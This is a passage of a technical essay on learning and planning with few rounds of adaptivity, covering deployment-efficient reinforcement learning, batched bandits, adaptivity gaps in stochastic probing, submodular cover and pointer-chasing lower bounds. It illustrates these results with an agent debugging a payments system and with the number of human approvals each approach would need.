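The number of deployments is a poor measure when a learner must keep regret low, as Qiao and Wang (2022) explain in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The learner knows nothing during its first deployment, so that deployment can last only about √T steps if regret over T steps is to stay on the order of √T. All deployments must be the same length, so the learner needs about √T of them, or 1,000 for a million steps. Researchers therefore use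 the number of deployments to measure how quickly a learner finds a good policy when losses along the way do not matter.

### The doubling rule

A learner limited only in how many times it can switch policies usually switches when the amount of information has doubled since the last change. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a policy based on half of the available data has error margins only about 1.4 times as wide as those of a policy based on all of it. Waiting to switch therefore increases regret by at most a constant factor.

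Bai and colleagues applied a version of this rule to Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each state at each step. Their algorithm keeps two copies of the estimates, a working copy that it updates after every episode and a delayed copy that it uses to choose actions. At first it refreshes the delayed copy every time it tries an action. Once it has tried an action in a given state and step about 10H² times, it refreshes that part of the delayed copy only when the number of tries has grown by a fixed percentage, so the number of refreshes is proportional to the logarithm of the number of tries. The prescribed action changes at most about H³SA log(N/A) times across all combinations of step and state.

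The factor H³ is large because the percentage has to be small, at 1/(2H(H+1)), or 0.12% for H = 20. The first phase is also long. It lasts for 4,000 tries of each combination of step, state and action, but in the example a million steps spread over 20,000 combinations provide only 50 tries of each on average, so the algorithm would rarely reach the point where it delays anything.

The rule works better when states resemble one another. A linear problem extends the linear bandit to many states: each pair of state and action has d known features, and the probabilities of the next state, like the rewards, are weighted sums of them. The learner can therefore learn about states it has never visited. For these and some more general problems, Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023), in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, measure the information gathered at step h by the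 determinant of the matrix

Σ(h) = I + sum over past episodes of φφᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and φ is the vector of features that the agent encountered at step h. The determinant grows as the data cover more directions. The learner changes its policy only when the determinant for at least one step has doubled since the last change.

The number of changes follows from how large the determinant can become. It starts at 1. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so after N episodes the determinant is at most (1 + N/d)^d. It can therefore double at most d × log₂(1 + N/d) times at each step, and over H steps the learner makes at most

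dH × log₂(1 + N/d)

policy changes. With 10 features, 20 steps and 50,000 episodes, this is about 2,460 changes, or one every 20 episodes on average. The same paper proves that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than N needs at least about dH changes, or 200 in this case.

If every change requires approval, the doubling rule concentrates the requests at the beginning, when a small amount of data doubles the total. It also makes their timing unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues object that the learner has to monitor the data continuously, so it cannot run the episodes of one period in parallel. Huang and colleagues add that preparing a new policy often takes so long that a service could not switch when the rule requires it.

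### Elimination in stages

The alternative is to set the schedule in advance and discard bad policies at the end of each stage, as successive elimination does with bandit options. The algorithm of Qiao and colleagues starts with every deterministic policy as a candidate. Stage k lasts 2N^(1 − 1/2^k) episodes, so the lengths grow as √N, N^(3/4), N^(7/8) and so on, as in the bandit schedule.

1. Explore crudely, one step at a time. For each of the SA pairs of state and action at step 1, find the candidate policy most likely to reach it and run that policy for a fixed number of episodes. Use the results to estimate what happens at step 1, then do the same for step 2, and continue up to step H.
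2. Set aside the transitions that occurred too rarely to estimate. Treat them as leading to an artificial dead end with no reward.
3. Explore again, using the rough estimates to choose one policy for each of the HSA combinations of step, state and action. Run all of these policies in a single batch.
4. Use the new data to calculate the value of every candidate policy, and drop those that fall short of the best by more than the margin of error.

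The learner can evaluate 10^2000 policies after running only tens of thousands because the value of every policy depends on the same HSA × S transition probabilities, or two million in the example. Once the learner has estimated these well, it can compute the value of a policy it has never run.

The learner can safely ignore rare transitions because it has looked for the policies most likely to reach them. If even those policies rarely reach them, the transitions have little effect on the value of any candidate policy.

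Each stage uses at most 2HSA policies and there are about log log T stages, so the algorithm switches policies about HSA log log T times. Qiao and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm with regret of order √T can switch fewer times. They constructed a problem that is as hard as a bandit with about HSA options. A deterministic policy can test only one option at a time, so the learner has to switch about HSA times to try them all. Repeating the comparison at increasing precision adds the factor of log log T.

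Without that factor, the minimum is about HSA switches for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T. A learner can reach this minimum by exploring in one stage and then committing to the best policy it finds, which gives regret of order T^(2/3), as in a bandit with two batches.

The size of the problem matters far more here than the number of steps. With a million steps, log log T is about 4, while HSA is 20,000.

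The algorithm has to go through the remaining policies one by one, which is impossible with 10^2000 of them. Its regret guarantee, of order √(H⁴S²AT), grows with T at the best possible rate but is larger than the best possible guarantee by a factor of H√S, which is 200 in the example.

### Mixed policies

The lower bound of HSA log log T switches applies to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state at the same step. A learner that may randomise needs far fewer switches. At the start of each episode, it picks a policy at random from a list and follows it for the whole episode, much as a company assigns each user at random to one of several versions of a service. The mixture counts as one policy in one deployment, so the learner can explore in many directions without switching.

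Huang and colleagues compared how many deployments a learner needs with deterministic and mixed policies in linear problems, where it must find a near-optimal policy using a number of episodes at most polynomial in the size of the problem. An episode has H steps, with about d independent directions to explore at each step. A deterministic policy explores only a fixed number of these directions, so the learner needs about dH deployments, which their algorithm achieves. With mixed policies, about H deployments are enough, one for each step. The number cannot fall much further, because each deployment can extend the learner's knowledge by only a few steps.

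The limit on the number of episodes is essential because, with exponentially many, a single deployment could run a mixture of all relevant policies, just as 10^20 attempts in a single round could solve the 20-step repair.

Qiao and Wang showed how to choose the mixture. For any set of policies that together can explore every direction, there is a mixture that, after n episodes, reduces the squared uncertainty about step h to at most about d/n for every policy in the set. One well-chosen mixture per step therefore replaces d separate policies. Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in H deployments. For high accuracy, it needs no more episodes, up to logarithmic factors, than the best algorithm they cite that may change its policy after every episode. However, choosing the mixture exactly takes exponential time in general.

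Zhang and colleagues used mixtures of policies to reduce regret. Their algorithm uses two passes of H batches for exploration, then about log log N batches for elimination, and runs only one policy per batch. The total is H + log log N batches, up to a constant factor, and the regret is close to the best that full adaptivity can guarantee. For each elimination batch, the algorithm generates N³ policies, many of which may be similar, and blends them into a single table that gives the probability of each action at each step and state. The computing time is polynomial, but the example would still take around 10^25 operations.

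### A minimum that depends on the number of features

In the problems above, the minimum number of batches comes mainly from the length of the episode. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, found a different source. They studied tasks with no fixed end, in which a reward one step later is worth γ times as much, with γ below 1. The long-run value of each action is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to find the weights, θ. It queries state-action pairs in batches, and each query tells it exactly what the reward is and what happens next.

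Each query gives one equation:

(φ − γφ⁺) · θ = r.

Here r is the reward, φ contains the features of the queried pair, and φ⁺ contains the features of the next state and the action the policy takes there. The next state matters because an action's value includes the value of the situation it leads to. Including the next state can also make the queries uninformative, because in some environments φ and γφ⁺ cancel in many directions, and the equation then gives no information about the weights in those directions.

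Johnson and colleagues proved that for any polynomial number of queries in the first batch, there is an environment in which about d^(1/4) dimensions remain undetermined. The learner can tell from the results which dimensions these are and aim the second batch at them, but by the same argument, d^(1/16) dimensions can still remain. With d = 65,536 features, that means about 16 undetermined dimensions after the first batch and 2 after the second. The learner needs about log log d batches to reduce the unknown part to a size that polynomially many queries can cover, so no fixed number of batches is enough for all d.

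This bound holds only for large d and does not apply when the number of actions is finite. For finding the best policy, it covers only learners that query individual states and actions directly, not those that run whole policies. It is unknown whether log log d batches are ever enough, and Johnson and colleagues note that a stronger result in geometry would raise the minimum to about log d. In their noise-free setting, a single batch solves any problem with a small table of states or a fixed number of steps.

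### Twenty steps, a hundred states and ten actions

The table applies the main bounds to the example, ignoring constants. A problem with separate states is a linear problem with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA = 1,000. The deployment counts are for finding a near-optimal policy, and the others are for regret.

| Count | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches needed with deterministic policies, for regret of order √T | HSA log log T | 86,000 |
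| Switches needed with deterministic policies, for any regret that grows more slowly than T | HSA | 20,000 |
| Deployments with deterministic policies | dH | 20,000 |
| Deployments with mixed policies | H | 20 |
| Batches that suffice for regret of order √T | H + log log N | 24 |
| Batches needed for regret of order √T | H/log_A N + log log N | 8 |

For linear problems in general, Qiao and Wang proved a similar lower bound of H/log_d T + log log T on the number of batches, and a lower bound of dH log log T on the number of switches.

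These figures indicate scale but don't guarantee performance over a million steps. The 86,000 switches exceed the 50,000 episodes available. The elimination algorithm would have only about 220 episodes for its crude first-stage exploration, to divide among 20,000 combinations. The first batch of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm would need more than three million episodes.

Full adaptivity would not solve this problem. The best regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of order √(H²SAT), which is about 632,000 when the total reward is at most 1,000,000. There is too much to learn from 50,000 episodes when the states have nothing in common. With a trillion steps, the same formula gives a regret of less than 0.1% of the maximum reward. At least about 7 batches would then be needed and about 25 would suffice, so the batch counts hardly change. However, the guarantees of both algorithms also contain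 additional terms, which are far too large for the guarantees to be useful even at a trillion steps.

An algorithm's burn-in cost is the amount of data it needs before its guarantee becomes meaningful. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm whose burn-in cost grows only in proportion to S and A, and whose number of switches grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

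In practice, algorithms change their policy far more often than the theoretical minimum. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that current practical algorithms still do so almost once per sample, even those designed to reuse data heavily. Che also lists as an open question whether any algorithm for linear problems can achieve regret of order √T with a number of policy switches that grows only as log log T.

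### Few sessions, many policies

If a person had to approve every batch before it ran, 24 sessions could be enough for 50,000 episodes, judging by the batch counts, but some of those sessions could be very large. In the elimination algorithm, a batch of crude exploration contains up to 1,000 policies, one for each pair of state and action, and the batch of fine exploration at the end of each stage contains up to 20,000. Each policy is a table of 2,000 entries, so the person would be approving up to 40 million entries in one session.

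With mixed policies, a person has only one table to approve per session, but it contains 20,000 probabilities and blends a vast number of policies. Mixing therefore reduces the number of approvals without reducing the variety of behaviour they permit. In either case, the person would realistically be approving the rule that generates the policies and a limit on how long they run. This leaves open whether anyone could review the policies themselves.

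The learner also chooses many of the policies in these batches because they reach states it has little data on, not because they seem best for the task. In the payments program, a batch might include policies that trigger a rare type of fault to see how the program behaves. Elimination limits how poorly the policies can perform in later stages, because it keeps only those whose estimated performance is close to the best. The first stage lacks this protection because no policies have been eliminated yet.

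Che describes a negative result about pessimistic learners, which assume low rewards wherever they have little data and so stay close to behaviour they have already tried. Such a learner cannot also guarantee an improvement every time it switches policies. An approver who wanted each new policy to be at least as good as the last, and rejected any that looked worse, could block the exploration that later improvements depend on.

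## Planning without repeated trials and the adaptivity gap

Agents in bandit problems and reinforcement learning improve by trying the same options many times, but many tasks happen only once. When a payments program goes down, an agent investigating the failure may have a dozen leads, such as a suspicious code change or an overloaded database, and time to follow only a few. Even if it already knows how often each kind of lead reveals the cause, adaptivity helps because the agent can choose its next lead based on the results of earlier ones.

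The standard model of this situation is stochastic probing. There are n elements, here leads, and each is active with a known probability, independently of the others. Probing an element reveals whether it is active. Constraints limit what the agent may probe, for instance to five leads, and a function f gives the value of the active elements the agent finds. Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, give the example of kidney exchange, where an expensive test shows whether a possible match would work and the planner wants to arrange as many transplants as possible on a limited testing budget.

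An adaptive strategy is a decision tree that specifies the first lead and then the next lead for each possible result. A fixed list specifies all the leads at the start. The adaptivity gap is the largest ratio, across all problems in a class, of the best tree's expected value to the best list's. If the gap is 2, the best list always achieves at least half the expected value of the best tree. The retained share is a different measure, and it is zero for any fixed list because a list is a single round.

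Suppose fault A blocks 100 orders a day and fault B blocks 60. Two leads each have a 50% chance of revealing the cause of A, and a third has a 50% chance of revealing the cause of B. The agent has time to follow two of the three.

- If it lists both leads on A, it finds the cause with a probability of 75%, which is worth 75 orders a day on average.
- If it lists one lead on A and the lead on B, it gains 50 + 30 = 80.
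- If it adapts, it starts with a lead on A. After a success it turns to B, and after a failure it tries the other lead on A. It gains 0.5 × (100 + 30) + 0.5 × 50 = 90.

The best list therefore keeps 89% of the value of the best tree. This tree can be written in one sentence, so a developer could approve it in advance without losing any value, as with the chess policy. But with 20 leads, a tree can have more than a million nodes, too many for anyone to read. The adaptivity gap measures how much value is lost by replacing such a tree with a list that a person can check.

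### Following the tree on imagined outcomes

We can prove that some list does well by building one from the best tree. The agent draws an imagined result for each lead, using the true probabilities, and follows the tree as if these results were real. It writes down the leads along the path and then actually probes all of them.

In the example, the agent tosses a coin to imagine the result of the first lead on A. An imagined success gives a list of one lead on A and the lead on B, worth 80, and an imagined failure gives a list of both leads on A, worth 75. The average is 77.5, so at least one of the lists is worth at least that much. The agent loses value when the imagined and real results differ, for example when it moves on to B after an imagined success although fault A is still unsolved.

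Bradac and colleagues prove that this loss is never more than half:

1. At the first lead, let I be the imagined find and R the real one. They are independent draws with the same odds, so they have the same average value.
2. Compare the list with a stronger strategy that follows the tree and keeps both I and R. It does at least as well as the adaptive agent, because extra finds do no harm.
3. I and R together are worth at most the sum of their separate values. The stronger strategy therefore gains on average at most twice the value of R, and the list gains R.
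4. For the rest of the path, treat both strategies as already holding I and R. This can only reduce what the list gains later, because a new find is worth no more to someone who already holds more.
5. The rest of the tree is a smaller problem of the same kind, so the same argument applies to the next lead, and so on to the end.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on diminishing returns. A function f has this property, and mathematicians call it submodular, if

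f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {j}) − f(T) whenever T contains S.

For example, a second explanation of fault A adds no value once the agent has the first. Step 2 also requires that extra finds never reduce the value.

Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla had used the same random path to prove a bound of 3 in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (2016). Both proofs allow almost any constraint on the order of probing, such as a limit on how far a robot can travel, as long as the agent may stop early. The list is always permissible because it is a path the adaptive agent might have taken.

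### How much a fixed list can lose

The size of the gap depends on the objective and on what the agent may probe.

| Objective | What the agent may probe | Adaptivity gap | Value a fixed list can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Sets that form a matroid, such as "at most k leads" | e/(e−1), about 1.58 | At least 63% |
| Diminishing returns | Any sequences that the agent may cut short | 2 | At least 50% |
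| Submodular norm of numerical results | Any family of sets that includes all their subsets | At most 2 | At least 50% |
| Number of matches in a kidney exchange | Any sequences that the agent may cut short | At most 4 | At least 25% |
| Total value of the finds, with arbitrary rules on which ones the agent may keep together | Any family of sets that includes all their subsets | At least about log² n | A shrinking share as n grows |
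| Arbitrary | At most k elements | Unbounded | No guarantee |

A matroid is a family of permitted sets in which every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and some element of a larger set can always be added to a smaller one to form another permitted set. "At most k leads" and "at most one lead from each team" both define matroids. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) proved that the gap under matroid constraints is exactly e/(e−1). *Submodular Dominance and Applications* (Qiu and Singla, 2022) extended the 63% guarantee to some other constraints, those that let a planner choose permitted sets at random so that including one element makes the others less likely to be included.

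Fixed lists lose nearly the full 37% when success takes many unlikely attempts. Suppose there are 100 equally important faults, each with a large supply of leads that succeed 1% of the time, and the agent can follow 10,000 leads. The best fixed list gives each fault 100 leads and solves about 63 faults. An adaptive agent works on each fault until it solves it, and solves about 96. An agent with two rounds could follow 57 leads per fault and then divide the remaining leads among the unsolved faults. It would solve about 74, retaining only about a third of the adaptive agent's gain over the fixed list.

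A list can lose half the value when the constraints also govern the order of work. In an example by Bradac and colleagues, restated here in terms of repairs, each attempt on a fault succeeds 1% of the time. Each attempt also reduces the value of every fault not yet started by 1%, and the agent cannot return to a fault it has left. An adaptive agent that stays with each fault until it succeeds collects on average 1.99 times the value of the first fault. If a list instead gives the first fault k attempts, the agent solves it with probability 1 − 0.99^k, and the later faults keep only 0.99^k of their value. These two fractions add up to 1, so no list yields more than the value of the first fault.

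In both examples, the adaptive agent follows a one-sentence policy: stay with a fault until it is solved, then start the next. These worst cases are therefore an argument against fixed lists of actions, not against approving a policy once.

Some results are numbers instead of successes or failures. An agent might test several configurations and keep the fastest, or add up the three largest savings it finds. Patton, Russo and Singla (2023), in *Submodular Norms with Applications To Online Facility Location and Stochastic Probing*, call such objectives submodular norms if they have a form of diminishing returns. The adaptivity gap for submodular norms is at most 2. For any norm that ignores which element produced which result, the gap is at most of order log n.

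Diminishing returns fail when finds are valuable only in certain combinations. In *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, Rubinstein and Singla (2026) constructed problems with an adaptivity gap of at least about log² n, where one arbitrary rule limits what an agent may probe and another limits which finds it may keep together. Li, Lu and Zhang had shown in 2025 that the gap never exceeds some power of log n.

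In the problems with the large gap, the elements form a branching tree, the agent can keep only what it finds along a single path, and the most valuable elements are near the root. An adaptive agent probes all the branches at a fork, follows an active one and then moves on to the less valuable elements beyond it. An agent with a fixed list has to guess the path in advance. Rubinstein and Singla conclude that under uncertainty it is better to settle high-stakes decisions early. An agent with few rounds could therefore use its first round for the questions that matter most.

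With arbitrary objectives, the loss has no limit, because all the value may depend on one sequence of steps that a planner using a fixed list has to guess, as in the 20-step repair. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the gap grows exponentially with n, even though the only constraint is a cap on the number of probes.

Being able to discard a find also matters when some finds are harmful. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh count everything the agent picks, and in their model the gap is unbounded if an extra element can reduce the value. Gupta and colleagues let the agent choose at the end which finds to keep, and prove that the gap is then at most 40 for objectives with diminishing returns. A bound of 40 is too large to be reassuring in practice, but the contrast between the two results suggests that a fixed plan is safer when the agent can undo its edits.

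### One look at an uncertain budget

An agent may know the value of each action but not how much of its budget the action will use. For example, it may have a two-hour maintenance window to install improvements, knowing the value of each but not how long it takes to install. If the work overruns, the system rolls everything back. This is a risky version of the stochastic knapsack problem. In *Stochastic Knapsack*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study how much an agent gains from checking its remaining budget k times, which corresponds to k + 1 rounds. They study this partly because every follow-up question to an AI agent takes time and money.

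They prove that the best plan with one look can be worth up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, times the best plan with none, but no more. In some problems full adaptivity is worth twice as much as no looks, so in those problems it is worth at least 2/1.69, or about 1.18, times as much as one look. The best proven upper limit on the ratio between full adaptivity and one look is 8.26, so it is unknown whether one look can always capture most of the value. With a larger but constant number of looks, the limit falls to about 6.44. The best earlier algorithm guaranteed only a factor of 8, even though it could look after every item.

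### Reaching a target

In all these problems, the agent has limited resources and tries to get as much value as possible. If it must instead reach a fixed target using as few resources as possible, a fixed list can perform extremely badly.

Suppose a crash has corrupted 1,000,000 order records. A bulk repair fixes all but one, chosen at random. Each record also has an individual repair, and every repair counts as one action. An adaptive agent runs the bulk repair, sees which record is still wrong and fixes it, using two actions. An agent with a fixed list runs the bulk repair, then works through the individual repairs in a set order until every record is correct, which takes about 500,000 actions on average. Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018) use an example of this kind in *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*.

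If the agent could take only two actions and wanted to fix as many records as possible, a fixed list would lose almost nothing, since the bulk repair alone fixes 99.9999% of them. The gap between the fixed list and an adaptive plan arises entirely from the requirement to fix the last record.

The general problem is stochastic submodular cover. Each item has a cost and an uncertain result, and the agent chooses items until a whole-number measure of progress with diminishing returns reaches a target Q. With M rounds, the agent orders the remaining items at the start of each round and works through them until progress reaches a threshold. It may check its progress during a round but may not change the order.

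In a stricter version, the agent commits to a whole set of items in each round and can't stop partway. To be certain of reaching the target, it would have to include every remaining item in the last round, so researchers require only a high probability of success. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) shows that when M is large, this version needs only about twice as many rounds and increases the expense by only a constant factor.

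Two rounds solve the record problem perfectly, but not once there is a second layer of uncertainty. Suppose the records belong to 1,000 regions of 1,000 records each. The bulk repair now misses one whole region, and a regional repair misses one record in its region. An agent with three rounds needs three actions. With two rounds it needs about 500, because it has to guess either the region or the record. With one round it needs about 500,000. Agarwal and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this problem to show that for any M, some problems take few actions with M + 1 rounds but at least about Q^(1/M)/M³ times as many with M.

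### A target of one million

An agent with M rounds can always keep its cost to about Q^(1/M) times that of full adaptivity, up to a factor of log Q. To see why, suppose a round has to reduce the remaining target from q to q/b. The planner does not know what will still be missing after the agent uses the items already on the list, so it takes one possible outcome of those items and adds a low-cost set that would suit that case. It then repeats this for other possible outcomes. Each set costs about as much as the fully adaptive agent's items.

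If the list still leaves more than q/b uncovered on average, a set designed for a new case must typically add progress of order q/b. Total progress cannot exceed q, so the planner needs only about b sets. Reducing the remaining target by a factor of b in one round therefore takes about b times as many resources as full adaptivity.

Over M rounds, the reductions multiply while the work adds. Total work is lowest when every reduction is equal, so b^M = Q and b = Q^(1/M). The table shows the result for Q = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, with work given as a multiple of what the fully adaptive plan needs.

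| Rounds, M | Target remaining after each round | Cost, Q^(1/M) | Retained share | Lower bound, Q^(1/M)/M³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000; 0 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 125 |
| 3 | 10,000; 100; 0 | 100 | 99.99% | 3.7 |
| 6 | 100,000; 10,000; 1,000; 100; 10; 0 | 10 | 99.999% | Below 1 |

As in the bandit problem, the retained share looks excellent long before the cost is acceptable. The cost also falls more slowly here than regret does with more batches in the bandit problem. The lower bound is informative only for very small M. At six rounds, it does not rule out a plan with a cost as low as that of a fully adaptive one.

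With about log₂ Q rounds, or 20 when Q is a million, each round only has to halve the remaining target, and Q^(1/M) falls to 2. The other factor, ln Q, is still about 14. More rounds would not remove it, because under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost below the order of log Q times the optimum, even if it adapts after every item. For any agent that has to compute its plan in a reasonable time, a logarithmic number of rounds is therefore as good as full adaptivity, up to a constant factor. A single round is much worse because the agent must list items for every possible remainder, down to the last unit, before it has seen any of them.

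Ghuge and colleagues tested their algorithm on two social networks, where the agent had to choose people whose uncertain influence would together reach a target number of members. Six or seven rounds were nearly as good as full adaptivity, but they cost only about 8% less than a single round. The benefit of adapting can evidently be much smaller in real problems than in the worst case. However, the targets were only half of the members in one network and a quarter in the other. Many combinations of people can reach such a target, so the experiments did not test the search for the last few members, where a fixed list does worst.

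### When one result bears on another

The 63% and 50% guarantees assume independent results. Leads in a real investigation are rarely independent, because one cause usually produces several symptoms. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 settings is causing the crashes, and ten yes-or-no checks give its number in binary. An agent that runs the checks first finds the faulty setting in 11 actions. An agent following a fixed list has to try the settings one by one, which takes about 512 actions on average. With only 11 actions, it finds the fault about 1% of the time, while an adaptive agent always does. The adaptivity gap is therefore about 93, even though the objective is simply whether the agent has found the fault.

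Two rounds close this gap, because the ten checks do not depend on one another and can run as one batch. Ghuge and colleagues, who use this construction, show that with s possible scenarios, M rounds require at most about s^(1/M) times as much testing as full adaptivity, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that this bound is nearly the best possible. For a million possible causes, the bound gives the same figures as the table above.

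They also tested the method on a medical database of 415 chemicals and 79 symptoms. The task was to identify the chemical a patient had been exposed to by checking as few symptoms as possible. Within three rounds, the number of checks came very close to log₂ 415, or about nine, the theoretical minimum for yes-or-no questions. When the checks differed in cost, the total cost fell most sharply within the first four rounds. An agent looking for the cause of a crash may therefore do almost as well with a few batches of diagnostic checks, each chosen using the results of the last, as it would by choosing every check separately.

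## Tasks that need many rounds

In many investigations, each answer determines the next question, unlike in the ten yes-or-no checks in the last example. A failed order leads to a transaction record, which lists a settlement file, which identifies the server that wrote it. The agent cannot open that server's log until it knows which server wrote the file.

### Pointer chasing

Pointer chasing is the mathematical model of such investigations. Each of n records contains the number of another record. The agent starts at record 1, opens the record it names, and continues until it has opened k records. Its task is to find the content of the last one. An agent that reads each record before choosing the next needs k reads and k rounds.

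To finish in fewer rounds, the agent must open some records on the path before it knows they are on it. Suppose n is 1,000,000, k is 8 and the references are random. In the first round, the agent opens record 1 and a random sample of the others. Each of the seven later records on the path saves one round if it is in the sample. The table shows how many records the agent must read for at least a 90% chance of success.

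| Rounds | Records read |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 280,000 |
| 4 | 720,000 |
| 2 | 920,000 |
| 1 | 985,000 |

With seven rounds instead of eight, the agent has to read 35,000 times as much. If it is limited to 1,000 reads, it always succeeds with eight rounds but succeeds only 0.7% of the time with seven. Its retained share with seven rounds is therefore below 1%, whereas in the two-option bandit two rounds out of a million kept about 99%.

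A cleverer method than random sampling would not help much. The proof uses two players, Alice and Bob, who each hold a table of n references. The path alternates between the tables, and the players take turns sending messages, so each message is a round. With k messages, they announce the next reference each time, which takes about k log₂ n bits in total, or 160 bits for eight links and a million records.

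In 1991, Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson proved that players with only k − 1 messages need vastly more. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, give their bounds as follows, up to constant factors:

- players who do not randomise need n − k log n bits, or about a million in the example;
- players who may randomise, and who need the right answer only two times in three, need n/k² − k log n bits, or about 15,500.

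Later work strengthened both results. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) gives a short proof that players who do not randomise need at least n/8 bits, or 125,000 in the example. Mao and colleagues raised the bound for randomising players to the order of n/k + k bits. This nearly matches the best known method, which again uses sampling. Alice and Bob exchange 10n/k random entries from each table at the start, and skip a message when the path reaches a sampled entry. With 100 links and a million records, they exchange 100,000 entries from each table, and the path misses the sample less than once in 20,000 attempts.

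Nisan and Wigderson's proof removes one round at a time. A player who sends a short message before knowing which entry will matter can convey very little about that entry. Removing the message therefore barely reduces the chance of success, and it leaves a path one link shorter, to be followed in one fewer round. After enough repetitions, the players have to guess the answer without communicating.

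Losing a single round matters less on very long paths. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) showed that once k exceeds √n, or 1,000 links in the example, players with k − 1 rounds need little more communication than players with unlimited rounds. Following a path that long already takes a lot of communication. The result does not help a developer who wants to hold four meetings, because the players still use almost as many rounds as there are links.

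Pointer chasing needs many rounds, but not necessarily many approvals. A developer could approve a one-sentence policy once, such as "Open the record named in the current one, up to eight times, and change nothing." But that approval would cover access to any of the million records, because nobody knows in advance which ones the path will reach. If some records are confidential, or if following a link means restarting a server, the developer may want to see each link first, which raises the number of approvals to k.

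### The hierarchy theorem

A path can have any number of links, so no fixed number of rounds is enough to follow every path. Canonne and Gur (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*. Property testing is the study of algorithms that read a small part of a large object and decide whether it has some property or is far from having it. An object is far from having a property if more than a given fraction of its entries would have to change for it to have that property.

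Their theorem covers every n and every k up to some power of n. For each pair, there is a property that a tester with k + 1 rounds can check with about k reads, up to logarithmic factors, but any tester with k rounds needs on the order of n reads. The paper's proof supports a weaker bound, n/(k² log n), for k up to about the cube root of n. If n = 1,000,000, a tester with seven rounds would need about 1,000 reads under this weaker bound, while one with eight rounds would need about eight, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

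The proof turns pointer chasing into a testing problem:

1. Take a table of n references, follow the path, and ask whether the last reference is an even number. This takes k + 1 reads in k + 1 rounds.
2. Suppose an algorithm could find the answer in k rounds with few reads. Alice and Bob, each holding half of the table, could run it together by exchanging about log n bits per read. They would then need less communication than Nisan and Wigderson proved necessary.
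3. Encode the table with an error-correcting code, so that any two different tables become far apart. Finding the answer is now a matter of testing whether the encoded table has a property. The code also lets a tester recover any original entry from a few reads.

Canonne and Gur also give a more natural example. Suppose a payments company wants to know whether money circulates in loops of exactly five accounts, in a network where each account deals with only a few others. A tester can start at random accounts and look outward, one layer of neighbours per round. With three rounds, the number of reads it needs does not depend on the size of the network. If it has only two rounds, it needs at least about √n reads for a network of n accounts, or 1,000 for a million accounts. Longer loops need more rounds, and the same gap appears whenever the tester is one round short.

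The theorem implies that whatever limit M a developer or regulator sets on the number of rounds, some task needs few queries with M + 1 rounds but many with M. It does not show that such tasks are common. Canonne and Gur designed their main example to make this gap large, and they leave open whether natural problems have gaps as large. They also ask whether the number of queries needed for a single problem could keep falling sharply with each added round.

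For some problems, the loss from having few rounds is limited. Canonne and Gur cite results showing that adaptivity does not help in testing linear properties, and that in networks with many connections it at best reduces the number of reads to its square root. Any investigation of q yes-or-no questions can also run in a single round of 2^q − 1 questions, which cover every question the agent might have wanted to ask. Ten questions become 1,023, which a computer may well be able to run, but 30 become about a billion.

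A task can also look sequential even though its steps don't have to be done one at a time. Suppose one of the last million changes to the payments program introduced a fault, and the agent can test any version. Binary search finds the change with 20 tests in 20 rounds. If the agent has only three rounds, it can test about 100 evenly spaced versions in each, narrowing the range by a factor of 100 each time. This takes about 300 tests in total, and it works because the agent can choose useful versions to test before it knows the earlier results. Pointer chasing doesn't allow this, because the records read so far show only where the next one is.

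### When the best option changes

The bandit results that required only a few rounds assumed that each option's average reward stays the same. In practice, colleagues may release a new version of the payments program, and the best repair strategy may stop working.

Even one unexpected change makes long batches costly. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* proves this with two options that pay nothing at first. At a random moment, one of them starts to pay 1 at every step, and it continues to the end. The player cannot react until the current batch is over, so it loses on average at least a quarter of that batch's length. Since long batches are also more likely to contain the change, the expected regret is at least

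(t₁² + t₂² + … + t_M²)/(4T),

where the t's are the lengths of the batches. This is smallest for equal batches, where it equals T/(4M). With a million steps and five equal batches, the bound is 50,000. For the five-batch schedule that minimises worst-case regret with stable options, it is about 80,000, although the same schedule loses only about 1,250 when the options are stable.

When a change could come at any time, a developer should therefore keep reviewing at regular intervals instead of lengthening the intervals, as it would for stable options. Bringing the bound down to 1,000 would take 250 batches. Choosing batch lengths along the way does not help, because the earlier results don't indicate when the change will come.

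A suitable policy could reduce approvals here too. A developer could approve the rule "try every strategy on one fault an hour and use whichever has done best recently", and the agent would react to the change within hours. The bound of T/(4M) applies only when the agent must wait until the batch ends to use any result.

An adversarial bandit is the extreme case of change. An opponent fixes the reward of every option at every step before play begins, in any pattern, and regret compares the player with the best single option in hindsight. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* shows that with M batches of preset length, the best achievable regret over K options is of order

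√(T(K + T/M)),

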